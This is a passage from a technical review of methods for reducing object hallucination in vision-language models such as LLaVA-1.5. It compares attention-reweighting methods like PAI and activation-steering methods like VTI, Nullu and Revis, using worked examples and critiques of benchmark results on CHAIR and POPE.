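These patterns overlap, which makes the cause hard to identify. If hallucinations come late and the image's share of attention falls over time, hallucinated words will have a low image share even if neither causes the other. Some of the fall also happens simply because the text gets longer. A model that weighed all positions equally would give 576 image tokens 96% of its attention when there were 24 other tokens, but only 72% once it had written 200 more. A falling share therefore doesn't prove that the model has stopped using the picture, though proponents can reply that this dilution is itself the problem.

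A model can also hallucinate a word when its attention to the image is high. Lu, Zhou and Shi (2025), in *MDSAM*, plotted LLaVA-1.5's attention to the image during one caption. It peaked at "bench" and "sidewalk", which were in the picture, but also at "umbrella", which was not. They still blame hallucination on low attention to the image overall.

### Attention sinks

Much of the attention that doesn't go to the image goes to attention sinks, which are tokens that draw attention without carrying relevant content. The best-known sink is the beginning-of-sequence token, a marker at the start of the input. Zhu, Zare Zade and colleagues (2026) point out in *BOS Summary* that every later token can attend to this marker, but the marker can attend only to itself, so it contains no information about the picture or the question. A common explanation for sinks is that an attention head's weights must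 sum to one, so the weight has to go somewhere even when no other token is useful to that head.

Some image tokens are also attention sinks. In *See What You Are Told*, Kang, Kim and colleagues (2025) noticed that LLaVA-1.5 attends strongly to the same few patches whether the current word is "knife" or "cup", even though the patches show neither. The hidden states of these tokens have extremely large values in the same few fixed dimensions as the beginning-of-sequence token. Hiding these tokens from the model hardly worsened its answers.

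*VisiPruner* (2025) offers a reason. When a token receives attention, the information in its value vector is mixed into the next hidden state. Visual sinks have unusually small value vectors, so they contribute little however much attention they get. In one example, removing the visual sinks shifted almost all of their attention to sinks in the system prompt rather than to informative patches.

The total attention on the image is therefore a poor measure of how much visual information the model uses. A method can raise the total by adding attention to sinks and change very little.

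### How PAI works

Liu and colleagues' method, PAI, goes through these steps for every new token:

1. Find the layers in which the attention sink has appeared, judging by how similar the hidden states have become. Leave the shallower layers unchanged.
2. In every head of the remaining layers, take the scores $s_{nj}$ that the last position *n* gives to each image token *j*, before they become weights. Raise each score in proportion to its absolute value:

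$$s'_{nj} = s_{nj} + \alpha\,|s_{nj}|.$$

3. Turn all the scores into weights as usual. The text tokens lose what the image tokens gain.
4. Run the model again with the same instruction and text but no image, and combine the two sets of logits:

$$z^{\text{PAI}}_w = \gamma\,z_w - (\gamma - 1)\,z^{\text{text}}_w.$$

5. Choose the next token with any decoding method.

Step 4 uses VCD's formula with $a = \gamma - 1$, but removes the image where VCD adds noise to it. At the recommended $\gamma = 1.1$, the contrast is a tenth as strong as it is at VCD's usual setting.

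Step 1 is restricted because of the attention sink, a token that receives much of the attention but carries no content. In the shallow layers, attention is still spread over tokens with real content, so boosting the image would take weight from the question. In the deeper layers, the beginning-of-sequence token is a sink, and most of the weight the image gains comes from it. According to Wang, Yang and Zhou, the sink appears abruptly in LLaVA-1.5. The first layer attends mostly to the image and the second to the question, and the sink is present by the third.

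PAI does not select which heads to boost. Liu and colleagues argue that selection is unnecessary because heads with low image scores get a smaller boost. But the boost depends on the absolute value of the score, so it is small only for scores near zero, and a head with strongly negative image scores gets a large boost.

Suppose a head has two image tokens, one showing a fork and one showing bare tablecloth, and one text token. With $\alpha = 0.5$, the scores and weights change as follows:

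| | Score before | Weight before | Score after | Weight after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fork patch | 1.0 | 25.9% | 1.5 | 35.9% |
| Tablecloth patch | −1.0 | 3.5% | −0.5 | 4.9% |
| Text token | 2.0 | 70.5% | 2.0 | 59.2% |

The image's share of the attention rises from about 30% to about 41%. However, attention to the irrelevant tablecloth patch rises by the same factor as attention to the fork.

The problem can be worse with real images, which have hundreds of patches. A patch that scores −4.0 gets a boost of 2.0, four times the fork's. If one fork patch scored 1.0 and 500 background patches scored −4.0, the boosts would cut the fork's share of the attention within the image from 23% to 6%. Visual sinks also get a large boost, because their scores are high and positive.

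*Focus Matters* (2026) suggests that irrelevant patches may contribute to hallucination. It replaced the value vectors of low-attention tokens with an average, which removed whatever was specific to each token. This lowered the log-probability of hallucinated object words by 0.156, or about 14% less probability, and had a much smaller effect on words for real objects. If low-attention tokens do contribute to hallucination, a method that boosts them along with the rest offsets some of its own benefit.

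### What PAI achieved

Liu and colleagues tested PAI on detailed descriptions of 500 MS COCO photographs. With greedy decoding, PAI lowered LLaVA's CHAIR-S from 46.6% to 24.8% and its CHAIR-I from 13.4% to 6.9%. It also lowered CHAIR-S for Shikra, from 51.2% to 37.6%, and for MiniGPT-4, from 32.8% to 26.3%. The baseline also used greedy decoding, so the improvement does not come from cutting off improbable tokens.

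The gain on POPE was much smaller, with LLaVA's accuracy rising from 84.8% to 85.8%. This fits the argument, because a yes-or-no answer ends before the text can reduce the image's share of attention, and Liu and colleagues found larger gains in multi-turn conversations. On MMHal-Bench, a harder set of questions, PAI improved answers about the attributes of objects but made no noticeable difference to answers about comparisons and spatial relations.

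PAI is very sensitive to its strength. The next table shows results for LLaVA-1.5-7B with $\gamma$ fixed at 1.1. F1 combines precision (the share of mentioned objects that are in the image) with recall.

| Strength $\alpha$ | CHAIR-S | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 46.2% | 75.9 |
| 0.1 | 47.4% | 76.9 |
| 0.4 | 42.4% | 76.9 |
| 0.5 | 24.6% | 74.7 |
| 0.6 | 7.8% | 62.6 |
| 0.7 | Output broke down | – |

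Almost all of the benefit appears between 0.4 and 0.5, and at 0.6 the captions omit many real objects. CHAIR-S stayed about the same at 0.1, which suggests that the text-only subtraction does little for LLaVA by itself. The safe range differs between models. MiniGPT-4, which has only 32 image tokens, needed a strength of 0.2, while Shikra needed 0.6.

Liu and colleagues also tried adding a constant 1.0 to the score of every image token, following an earlier method called Prompt Highlighter. In the fork example, this would raise the image's share of attention to 53%, compared with 41% for PAI. But in LLaVA-1.5-7B it increased CHAIR-S from 46.2% to 52.8%, while PAI scored 23.4% in the same test. More attention to the image was not enough to reduce hallucination, so either its distribution over patches and layers must matter or PAI's other components do.

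Restricting the intervention to deeper layers mattered a great deal for Shikra. Without the restriction, its CHAIR-S went back up to 56.4%, about the same as with no intervention. LLaVA's CHAIR-S fell further without it, to 20.6%, but its F1 also dropped, to 71.7.

### Choosing which image tokens to raise

Later methods try to be more selective. *PAINT* (Arif, Dip and colleagues, 2025) boosts attention only to patches that the vision encoder treats as important. CAAC, from Fazli and colleagues, first evens out attention over the patches, then boosts attention to the image only when the model's confidence in the next word is low. MDSAM reuses the patches that drew the most attention in earlier layers. VAALE, from *Attention to Details, Logits to Truth* (Wang, Li and Liu, 2026), favours patches that match the words of the prompt. The table gives their results for LLaVA-1.5-7B, again on detailed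 descriptions of 500 MS COCO photographs.

| Method | Baseline | CHAIR-S, baseline → method | PAI in the same experiment | Coverage of real objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAINT | Unmodified model | 46.2% → 17.6% | 24.6% | F1 75.9 → 71.8 |
| CAAC | Unmodified model | 55.2% → 39.2% | Not tested | Recall 73.8% → 73.9% |
| MDSAM | Greedy decoding | 48.4% → 37.8% | Not tested | Recall 76.9% → 77.0% (disputed below) |
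| VAALE | Beam search | 55.6% → 25.0% | 29.6% | F1 77.5 → 78.0 |

PAINT selects image patches before the language model starts. The CLIP encoder has an extra position that gathers information about the whole picture, and PAINT ranks the patches by how much attention they receive from this position. The top 25% in the encoder's first layer are the "local tokens", which hold visual detail such as a bird's beak. The top 25% in layer 24 are the "summary tokens", which are often background patches where the encoder has stored information about the whole scene. PAINT then applies PAI's formula with a strength of 0.7 for local tokens and 0.4 for summary tokens.

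The encoder does not receive the question, so PAINT boosts the same patches for every word of every answer. PAINT also boosts summary tokens, whose value is uncertain. *What Do Visual Tokens Really Encode?* (2026) found that the language model makes little use of the encoder's own sink tokens, which resemble PAINT's summary tokens. Boosting the summary tokens might recover scene information that the model would otherwise miss, or it might add attention to tokens that the model has learned to work without.

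PAINT's lead over PAI comes with a lower F1. When Liu and colleagues ran PAI without its layer restriction, it had nearly the same F1 as PAINT (71.7 and 71.8) and a CHAIR-S of 20.6%. At nearly equal F1, PAINT's advantage in CHAIR-S is therefore about three points instead of seven. PAINT's captions were also 188 tokens long, compared with about 97 at weak settings, but F1 fell, which could mean that the model was repeating itself. PAINT is also fragile, since raising the strength for local tokens from 0.7 to 0.8 cut F1 from 72.0 to 51.1. Three rows in the local-strength table match three rows in the summary-strength table to the last decimal, including caption length, so one of the tables may contain errors.

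CAAC corrects for the tendency of some image tokens to draw attention whatever the picture shows. When Fazli and colleagues gave InstructBLIP a plain black image, fewer than 10% of the image tokens accounted for more than half of the image's influence. CAAC records each head's attention to a meaningless image like this one and inverts it, so that the patches that usually get the most attention get less weight. The correction is partial (70% for LLaVA-1.5) and applies only in the first 10 layers.

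The second part of CAAC depends on confidence. If the most probable next token has a probability *p* below 0.25, CAAC discards the prediction and runs the model again, with every image score multiplied by

$$\lambda = p + 1.5\,(1-p).$$

Only 14% of tokens needed this second run. Because *p* must be below 0.25, $\lambda$ always lies between 1.375 and 1.5, so the confidence test works more like a switch than a gradual adjustment. Unlike PAI, multiplying also makes negative scores more negative. The tablecloth patch would fall from −1.0 to as low as −1.5, which is probably desirable for an irrelevant patch. But in a head where all the image scores were negative, the formula would reduce attention to the image, the opposite of its purpose.

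CAAC's captions were shorter, at 82 tokens instead of 104, but recall did not fall. On AMBER, another benchmark of image descriptions, CAAC cut the share of long descriptions with a hallucination from 48.1% to 24.8%, while the share of real objects the descriptions covered fell from 50.4% to 47.6%. On POPE's random questions, accuracy rose from 83.8% for the unmodified LLaVA-1.5 to 88.5% with CAAC. Some of that gain may come from the choice of decoding method, because the unmodified model scored about the same as direct sampling did in earlier tests.

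MDSAM assumes that patches which matter in one layer will matter in the next. At each layer, it takes the last position's attention to the image tokens, rescales it to run from 0 to 1, keeps the highest 70% and stores the result. It then averages the stored patterns from up to eight layers, with more weight on recent ones, and mixes the average into the current attention. A patch that drew attention only once, perhaps by accident, therefore gets a smaller boost than one that drew it repeatedly. But the rule doesn't exclude visual sinks, which also draw attention in layer after layer.

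It is unclear whether MDSAM preserves recall. Recall for LLaVA-1.5 is 77.0% in the main results but 72.8% in a later table, with identical CHAIR scores and caption length. The lower figure seems more plausible, because recall fell by more than three points in the other two models Lu and colleagues tested, MiniGPT-4 and DeepSeek-VL.

Lu and colleagues' results also raise doubts about how much selecting patches helps. In one experiment, keeping only the top 20% of patches gave a CHAIR-S of 32.2% and a recall of 68.7%. Keeping all of them and doubling the weight of the stored pattern gave almost the same result, 32.8% and 69.4%.

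VAALE is the only one of these methods that takes the question into account. Wang, Li and Liu criticize PAI for boosting patches unrelated to the task. Their method first has the model describe the image and puts the description before the user's question, so that the prompt contains words for things in the picture. It then multiplies two tables of attention scores, one from image tokens to prompt tokens and one from prompt tokens to image tokens. Two patches get a high value in the product if they relate to the same words. In layers 5 to 18 of LLaVA-1.5, VAALE uses these values to shift attention towards patches with strong links to the prompt.

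The description is the weak point because the unmodified model writes it. If the description mentions a fork that isn't in the image, the patches that most resemble a fork will get more attention, which could reinforce the mistake.

VAALE also changes the decoding. Beam search develops several candidate sentences in parallel and keeps the most probable ones, and VAALE adds a bonus for candidates that attend more to the image. It should therefore be compared with ordinary beam search. On Qwen2.5-VL-3B, greedy decoding gave a CHAIR-S of 45.8%, beam search alone lowered it to 29.4%, and VAALE lowered it to 17.8% with no loss of F1, so more than half of the total reduction came from beam search. VAALE's lead over PAI on LLaVA-1.5 is also uncertain. Liu and colleagues had reported a CHAIR-S of 21.8% for PAI with beam search, which is better than VAALE's 25.0%, though the two figures come from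 separate experiments.

These methods differ in how they distribute attention across patches. PAINT boosts the patches that stand out in the encoder, MDSAM reinforces the language model's existing attention patterns, and CAAC partly flattens them. Yet the papers all report fewer hallucinated objects. Each method may correct a different fault. Alternatively, the benefit may come mainly from disturbing the usual attention pattern, and the choice of patches may matter less than the papers suggest. Boosting the same number of randomly chosen patches would help distinguish these explanations, but PAINT, MDSAM and VAALE do not include this control.

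### Acting on the sinks or removing patches

Raising the image's scores takes attention from all the text, including the question. Kang and colleagues' method, VAR, takes it from the sink tokens instead. It finds the heads that already concentrate on the image and, within them, moves attention from the sinks to the other image tokens. This should do little harm, since hiding the visual sinks had barely affected the answers.

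MINT lowers attention to irrelevant patches without raising it for any others. It ranks the image tokens by the attention they receive in the second layer, hides all but the top ones from the deeper layers, and then contrasts the result with a run that has no image. Wang, Yang and Zhou justify this by interpreting the low attention to the image in later layers differently. They think the model has largely processed the image after two layers, so most of the later attention to it is redundant. If they are right, the small share of attention that Liu and colleagues observed does not necessarily mean that the model underuses the image.

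Zhu and colleagues change what the sink contains without changing the attention scores. At one layer, while the model reads the prompt, BOS Summary lets the sink, which is the beginning-of-sequence token, attend to the whole input so that it summarizes the picture and the question. Later tokens then pick up this summary through the attention they already give the sink. The sink also became less dominant, and more attention went to tokens with content. With Qwen3-VL-8B, accuracy on M3CoT, a test of multi-step reasoning about images, rose from 65.9% with step-by-step prompting alone to 68.1% with BOS Summary. On POPE, the method scored 89.3%, compared with 89.2% for the unmodified model when it answered directly.

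## The case for steering internal activations

Activation steering usually means adding a fixed vector to the model's hidden states as it writes. Its proponents argue that hidden states differ between grounded and hallucinated text. If the difference has a consistent direction, researchers can measure it once on example inputs and then shift the hidden states along it. The shift happens before the model computes its logits, so it can correct a mistake before the decoder picks a word. Basic steering also needs only one forward pass per token, while VCD needs two.

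The linear probe described earlier supports part of this argument because it could detect when the model had affirmed an absent object. In *REVIS*, Wu, Shi and colleagues (2026) looked for a similar difference in whole captions. They took 1,000 images, each with a correct caption and a false one, fed the captions to Qwen2.5-VL-7B as if it had written them, and recorded the hidden state at the final token. The states for correct and false captions overlapped a good deal in the early layers but formed separate clusters in the deep layers.

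This evidence is limited for two reasons. First, GPT-3.5 wrote the false captions by altering the correct ones, so the two name different objects, and some of the separation may come from the wording. Wu and colleagues used the final token to limit this effect, but the state there still depends on the words before it. Second, information that can be read from a hidden state can't necessarily be used to control the model. Huang makes this point about language models, where a direction that predicts whether a statement is true is only a candidate for steering.

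### How to build a steering vector

Most methods follow the same procedure:

1. Collect pairs of inputs that differ, as far as possible, only in grounding. One kind of pair combines the same text with a clean image and a corrupted one. Another combines the same image with a true caption and a false one.
2. Run the model on both inputs and record the hidden states at a given layer, either at the last token or averaged over all tokens. Call them $h_i^{+}$ for the grounded input of pair $i$ and $h_i^{-}$ for the other.
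3. Subtract, and average over the $N$ pairs:

$$v = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(h_i^{+} - h_i^{-}\right).$$

4. During generation, replace the hidden state $h$ with $h + a\,v$ at the chosen layers and token positions, where $a$ is the strength.

In step 3, some methods use the first principal component of the differences instead of their mean. This is the direction along which the differences vary most. It has no natural length, so researchers have to set the scale separately.

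The choice of positions in step 4 matters because a model doesn't reprocess the whole text for every new word. It stores what later tokens need from each earlier position and computes only the newest position. As Huang explains, an edit at the end of the prompt directly affects the first word of the answer, but it affects later words only if it changes something the model has stored. Steering every new token keeps the intervention active throughout the caption.

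Suppose hidden states had only two dimensions, and three photographs gave these results:

| Photograph | True caption | False caption | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (3, 2) | (2, 1.5) | (1, 0.5) |
| 2 | (3, 3) | (1, 2) | (2, 1) |
| 3 | (4, 3.5) | (1, 2) | (3, 1.5) |

The mean difference is $v = (2, 1)$. The first principal component points the same way, because all three differences lie on one line.

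Suppose the model describes a new photograph, which shows a fork but no spoon, and the model's hidden state is (1, 2). It computes the logit of "fork" as $1.0\,h_1 + 0.2\,h_2$ and the logit of "spoon" as $0.2\,h_1 + 0.8\,h_2$. "Spoon" has the higher logit, 1.8 to 1.4. Steering with $a = 0.5$ moves the state to (2, 2.5), and "fork" then has the higher logit, 2.5 to 2.4.

But the same push would also raise "fork" by 1.1 and "spoon" by 0.6 if the photograph showed a spoon and no fork. Adding a fixed vector just before the output gives each word a roughly fixed bonus or penalty, whatever the picture shows. Adding one in an earlier layer can have an effect that depends on the picture, because later layers combine the shifted state with information from the image tokens. The proponents' argument relies on this dependence, since a fixed vector cannot encode that a particular photograph contains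 a fork. It can improve grounding only by making the rest of the model use that information more.

### VTI steers the image encoder and the language model

VTI (2024) is the steering method that later papers most often use for comparison. It computes separate vectors for the image encoder and the language model. For the image encoder, it compares calibration images with randomly masked copies and averages over many masks to make the encoder's output more stable. For the language model, it compares true and false captions, as in the example. It then adds the language vectors at every layer.

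Three groups have since tested VTI on LLaVA-1.5, and it lowered CHAIR-S by 8 to 19 points in all three experiments. So its effect on this model has replicated better than VCD's.

VTI did worse on a newer model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B. When Wu and colleagues limited the model to 64 tokens, VTI lowered CHAIR-S from 14% to 9%, but with a limit of 512 tokens it raised CHAIR-S from 31% to 35%. The model's score on MM-Vet, a test of general skills such as reading text in pictures and spatial reasoning, fell from 70.2 to 56.4. Wu and colleagues were promoting a rival method and may not have tuned VTI as carefully as their own, but a drop that large suggests that the vector affected much besides grounding.

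### Nullu removes a subspace from the weights

*Nullu* (Yang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) edits the model once, before it generates anything. It also starts from true and false captions of the same image. For each pair, it averages each caption's hidden states over the tokens and subtracts the true caption's average from the false one's. Each result becomes one row of a matrix. A singular value decomposition, a standard way of finding the main directions in a matrix, then gives the $k$ directions that account for most of the differences. The paper calls the space they span the "HalluSpace".

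If the columns of $V$ are these directions and $W$ is a weight matrix in one of the model's layers, the edited matrix is

$$W' = (I - VV^{\top})\,W.$$

For an input $x$, written as a row of numbers, this gives $xW' = (x - xVV^{\top})\,W$, so the part of the input that lies in the subspace has no effect on the output. The new matrix is the same size as the old one, so generation requires no extra computation.

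Nullu removes a subspace from the state instead of adding a vector. This helps only if the subspace mostly contains what produces hallucinations, and it hurts if the subspace contains the visual evidence against them. Suppose true captions give the state (2, 0) and false ones give (2, 3), because the language prior adds 3 to the second number. Removing the second dimension turns both into (2, 0), which eliminates the prior's effect. In the fork example, however, the false captions lacked something that the true ones had. Removing the direction (2, 1) there would turn the state (1, 2) into (−0.6, 1.2), and the lead of "spoon" would grow from 0.4 to 1.2.

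Yang and colleagues try to show that the subspace contains the language prior by translating its directions into words. These words include "background" and "middle", which LLaVA-1.5 also used often when given a distorted image. But the researchers chose the most representative words for this comparison, so it is suggestive at best.

The Nullu paper relates its method to direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. In a simplified model, DPO's training update contains a term with the same difference between hidden states that Nullu estimates and removes. The update has a second term, for the difference between the output words, which has no counterpart in Nullu.

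In *Mitigating Entangled Steering in Large Vision-Language Models for Hallucination Reduction*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested Nullu on 1,000 photographs with greedy decoding. Nullu lowered LLaVA-1.5's CHAIR-S from 48.8% to 44.8% but barely changed its CHAIR-I, which went from 13.4% to 13.0%. For Qwen-VL, CHAIR-S fell from 38.7% to 34.2% and CHAIR-I from 14.3% to 10.3%.

### Revis separates visual information from the language prior

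Wu and colleagues think that VTI does damage because its vector mixes visual information with the language prior. Their method, Revis, computes two vectors from 100 captioned images. The raw visual vector $v$ is the average difference between the hidden states after a true caption with the image and after the same caption without it. The prior vector $p$ comes from runs with no image. It is the state after a false caption minus the state after a refusal such as "I don't see any image here," and is meant to capture the difference between guessing and admitting that there is no image.

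Revis then subtracts from $v$ the part that points along $p$:

$$v_{\perp} = v - \frac{v \cdot p}{p \cdot p}\,p.$$

Suppose the vector (2, 1) from the example is the raw visual vector and $p$ is (0, 1). The projected vector is then (2, 0). With $a = 0.5$, the state moves from (1, 2) to (2, 2), where "fork" scores 2.4 and "spoon" scores 2.0. The lead for "fork" is 0.4, compared with 0.1 for the raw vector, because the projection removed the part of the vector that favoured "spoon".

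Revis steers at only one layer and only at some tokens. It measures how closely the current hidden state aligns with $v_{\perp}$ and adds the vector when the alignment falls below a threshold based on correct answers. The layer is the deepest one where this alignment separates correct from incorrect answers on another 100 images.

Compared with greedy decoding, Revis lowered CHAIR-S from 54% to 30% on LLaVA-1.5-7B and from 31% to 25% on Qwen2.5-VL-7B. It lowered CHAIR-S by 2 to 7 points on five other models, from LLaVA-NeXT to InternVL3.5. The MM-Vet score on Qwen2.5-VL-7B rose from 70.2 to 72.2, so Revis avoided the damage that VTI had done.

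These tests used only 100 photographs, so the improvement on Qwen2.5-VL-7B amounts to six captions. As Wu and colleagues raised the strength from 1.0 to 2.0, CHAIR-S went from 27% to 26%, 29%, 25%, 30% and 29%, and the main result uses the setting that gave 25%. Much of the improvement could be chance. The improvement on LLaVA-1.5 is too large to be mostly chance. Many more of its captions were free of errors, but CHAIR-I, the share of mentioned objects that were absent, fell only from 15.8% to 14.2%. The number of real objects the captions covered might explain the discrepancy, but the paper doesn't report it.

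The choice of layer also raises doubts about the mechanism. In every model for which Wu and colleagues name the layer they steer, it is one of the last three. Little processing is left after that point, so Revis may come close to giving words fixed bonuses whenever its threshold is crossed. On POPE's adversarial questions, Revis raised the share of present objects that Qwen2.5-VL-7B recognised from 79.9% to 86.4%, but by the arithmetic used earlier, it also raised the share of absent objects the model affirmed from about 6% to about 11%. Both shares would also rise if Revis only gave "yes" a constant bonus.

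The method is also sensitive to its settings. Without the threshold, LLaVA-1.5 began a normal caption and then repeated the word "until" endlessly. Steering one layer later gave a CHAIR-S of 51%, and nearly half of the objects the model mentioned were not in the image.

### Steering in two directions, or only at some tokens

Activation Steering Decoding (ASD), from 2025, steers the hidden states both towards and away from hallucination. A run steered towards hallucination can serve as the degraded run in contrastive decoding, although a second run gives up the speed advantage of steering. *Steer Where It Matters* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that ASD lowered LLaVA-1.5-7B's CHAIR-S from 46.0% to 40.0% and raised its average POPE score from 85.1% to 87.9%. Most of the other ASD results in their table are blank, so they may have copied these figures from the original ASD paper, in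 which case the baseline could be different.

Zhang, Li and colleagues' own method, token-level visual-sensitivity steering (TLVS), starts from the observation that the image matters more for some words than for others. They had a model describe a picture and then measured, for each token $y_t$ of the description, how much the image changed its probability:

$$\Delta_t = \log p(y_t \mid \text{image}) - \log p(y_t \mid \text{no image}),$$

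with the same preceding text in both cases. Most values were near zero, and a small share of the tokens accounted for much of the total.

Averaging over all tokens is a problem if only a share $q$ of them depends on the image and the rest contribute noise. The average difference is then only $q$ times the true one. Scaling it back up also scales up the noise, so the expected squared error is about $1/q$ times what it would be with only the relevant tokens. For $q = 5\%$, that is a factor of 20.

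TLVS therefore compares the hidden states of the 5% of tokens with the largest $|\Delta_t|$ with those of the 5% with the smallest, and takes the first principal component of the differences as its steering vector. This vector may partly encode the type of word, because words that depend on the image tend to be nouns and colours, while words like "the" and "of" don't depend on it. TLVS also ignores the sign of $\Delta_t$, so the top 5% can include words that the image made less likely, some of which may be hallucinations.

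TLVS then trains the vectors, but not the model's weights, on examples in which people had corrected a model's hallucinations. At each step of generation, TLVS runs the model with and without the image and sets the steering strength according to how much the two predictions differ. It measures the difference by Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is zero for identical predictions. At an average token, the divergence is 0.09 and the strength is 0.14. The strength rises to 0.75 at a divergence of 0.75 and approaches its maximum of 1.5 at higher divergences. A cap lowers the strength when the model is already confident.

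Zhang, Li and colleagues found that hallucinated object words received more steering on average than correct ones. TLVS would barely steer in the worst case, where the language prior alone produces a word such as "fork", because the model would predict that word with or without the image and the divergence would be small. The image must therefore usually have had some influence where the model hallucinated.

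Compared with the unmodified models, TLVS lowered CHAIR-S on LLaVA-1.5-7B from 46.0% to 31.2% and raised average POPE accuracy from 85.1% to 89.8%. On Qwen2.5-VL-7B, it lowered CHAIR-S from 24.0% to 12.0%, but recall fell from 86.7% to 83.9% and POPE accuracy rose by only 0.4 points.

An experiment with AMBER descriptions from LLaVA-1.5-7B shows which parts of TLVS mattered:

| Version | Descriptions with a hallucination | Real objects covered |
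|---|---|---|
| Unmodified model | 36.4% | 50.3% |
| Initial vectors, fixed strength | 35.9% | 45.4% |
| Trained vectors, fixed strength | 28.1% | 44.5% |
| Trained vectors, adaptive strength | 19.7% | 51.8% |

The initial vectors, the only ones based only on a difference between hidden states, hardly reduced the share of descriptions with a hallucination. They lowered the share of mentioned objects that were not in the image from 12.0% to 7.4%, but the descriptions also covered fewer real objects. Most of the improvement came from the human corrections and the adaptive strength. This is evidence against the simple version of the argument, that a measured difference is enough to correct the model.

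In *SteerVLM*, Siyakumar, Zhang and colleagues (2025) replace the fixed vector with a small trained network that has 0.14% as many parameters as the model. The network computes a new adjustment for each token from two prompts, one describing the desired behaviour and the other its opposite. They trained it to change the attitude and theme of image descriptions, and used hallucination to test whether it works beyond that purpose.

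The next table gives the results of the main methods on LLaVA-1.5. Rows with the same baseline come from the same paper.

| Method | CHAIR-S, baseline → method | Recall, baseline → method |
|---|---|---|
| VTI | 48.8% → 40.7% | 77.7% → 75.1% |
| Nullu | 48.8% → 44.8% | 77.7% → 75.1% |
| VTI | 46.0% → 35.8% | 78.9% → 76.8% |
| ASD | 46.0% → 40.0% | 78.9% → 82.0% |
| TLVS | 46.0% → 31.2% | 78.9% → 82.2% |
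| VTI | 54.0% → 35.0% | Not reported |
| Revis | 54.0% → 30.0% | Not reported |

The newer methods, Revis and TLVS, beat VTI by about five points in their own papers. That lead is modest for Revis, given its 100 photographs, and TLVS benefited from human corrections.

### What else the vector may contain

A steering vector contains every consistent difference between the two sets of inputs, and grounding is only one of them. Zhang, Wang and colleagues express the difference between the hidden states for a clean and a corrupted image as a sum,

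$$d = \Delta_{\text{hall}} + \Delta_{\text{non-hall}},$$

where the first part concerns hallucination and the second covers everything else about how the model generates text. Subtraction alone cannot separate them. They found that VTI also made the model more likely to end its text early, which shortens captions, and that Nullu changed how often the model used common and rare words.

The vector may also include the model's general response to unusual images, because a photograph corrupted with noise or masks differs from the pictures the model saw in training. Adding the vector to the hidden states for an ordinary photograph would then correct for corruption that the photograph doesn't have.

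Leaving the image out avoids this problem but creates another, because averaging over many pictures removes whatever is specific to each one and may leave little more than a signal that a picture is present. Wu and colleagues found a possible example when they steered LLaVA-1.5 with increasing strength as it described a girl with a tennis racket. The caption gained details such as a yellow racket and a white shirt at a strength of 1.1, but at 1.5 the whole output was "image.jpg)". They suggest that the vector may encode the abstract concept of an image, though this is a single case.

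Zhang, Wang and colleagues designed MESA to obtain a cleaner vector by learning how to corrupt the image. They train a small network to alter the image tokens so that the model's predictions resemble those it gives for blurred, masked, noisy, scrambled or missing images. They also train it to leave predictions for less likely words unchanged, while those for the top few words can change. The steering vector is the first principal component of the resulting differences in hidden states. With greedy decoding, MESA lowered LLaVA-1.5's CHAIR-S from 48.8% to 31.0%, while recall fell from 77.7% to 75.8% and average length from 98.7 to 93.5.

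### The random-vector control

Any large enough change to the hidden states will alter the captions, and some alterations lower CHAIR without improving grounding. The most direct check is to replace the steering vector with a random one of the same length, at the same layers and tokens. LLaVA-1.5-7B's hidden states have 4,096 dimensions, so a random vector will be almost perpendicular to the steering vector, with a typical cosine of about 1/64. It changes the hidden states by the same amount but contains almost none of the supposed signal. If it lowers CHAIR-S as much as the steering vector does, the signal isn't responsible.

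Huang lists this control with two others for language models: matched statements with reversed labels, and paraphrases that preserve the fact. The reversed labels test whether the direction follows truth or only the sentence's form, and the paraphrases test whether it depends on particular wording. Another test is to reverse the vector. If $+v$ reduces hallucination by improving grounding, $-v$ should increase it, whereas a general disturbance would probably have similar effects with either sign.

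None of the comparisons cited above includes a random vector as a control. The Revis and TLVS papers do not report one anywhere, and both use only positive strengths. Without this control, their results show that the complete methods change the scores, but not that the vector's direction causes the change.

Revis comes closest by comparing the raw and projected vectors. With the raw vector, results deteriorated above a strength of 0.5 and the output broke down at about 0.7. The projected vector remained stable at higher strengths, which Wu and colleagues attribute to removing the language prior. But projection also shortens the vector, and their formulas do not scale it back up. They report that the raw and prior vectors are very similar in deep layers, but give no figure. If the cosine between them were 0.9, the projected vector would be only 44% as long as the raw one, and a strength of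 1.6 would change the activations by about as much as 0.7 did with the raw vector. The comparison therefore needs vectors of equal length. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that projection could shrink the vector if the two were nearly parallel, but say that this did not happen in their experiments.

An experiment with MESA suggests that the missing control could matter. Zhang, Wang and colleagues trained the corruption with each of its two goals separately. Training with only the hallucination goal lowered CHAIR-S from 48.8% to 46.4%. Training with only the second goal lowered it to 41.6%, even though nothing in that training pointed towards hallucination. This reduction was nearly as large as VTI's and about 40% of MESA's total. The vector was not random, however, since the training still left the most likely words free to change.

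## Whether yes-or-no scores rise because models see better

Much of the evidence for these methods comes from POPE, a benchmark of yes-or-no questions. Sceptics argue that contrastive decoding raises POPE scores by making the model more likely to answer "yes", whether or not the object is in the image.

Suppose the question is whether a photograph contains a fork. With the original image, "Yes" has a logit of 1.0 and "No" has 1.5, so greedy decoding outputs "No". With the noisy image, "Yes" falls to −1.0 and "No" stays at 1.5. VCD with $a = 1$ then gives "Yes" 2 × 1.0 + 1.0 = 3.0 and "No" 2 × 1.5 − 1.5 = 1.5, so the answer becomes "Yes". These four logits give the same result whether or not the photograph contains a fork, so the change could correct an omission or create a hallucination.

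Only the gap between the two logits matters here. Let $m$ be the logit of "Yes" minus that of "No" with the original image, and $m'$ the same gap with the degraded input. Contrastive decoding replaces $m$ with

$$m + a\,(m - m').$$

In the example, −0.5 becomes −0.5 + 2.0 = 1.5. If $m - m'$ is about the same for every question, the method only lowers the threshold for "yes". The model gets better at telling present objects from absent ones only if $m - m'$ is larger when the object is present.

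### Noise makes the model miss objects

VCD is supposed to work because noise brings out hallucinations, which the subtraction then removes. Yin and colleagues checked this by recording LLaVA-1.5-7B's answers to the degraded inputs alone. On the random MS COCO questions, the model answered "yes" to 39.2% with the original images but 28.2% with VCD's noisy ones. On the adversarial GQA questions, the share fell from 54.0% to 41.3%.

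The arithmetic used earlier shows that noise cut the share of present objects the model recognised on MS COCO from about 76% to 55%. Noise also cut the share of absent objects the model said were present, from 2.1% to 1.5% on MS COCO and from 23% to 20% on GQA. So the noisy run hallucinated slightly less than the normal one, and its main fault was missing objects. Subtracting the noisy run therefore pushes the answers towards "yes".

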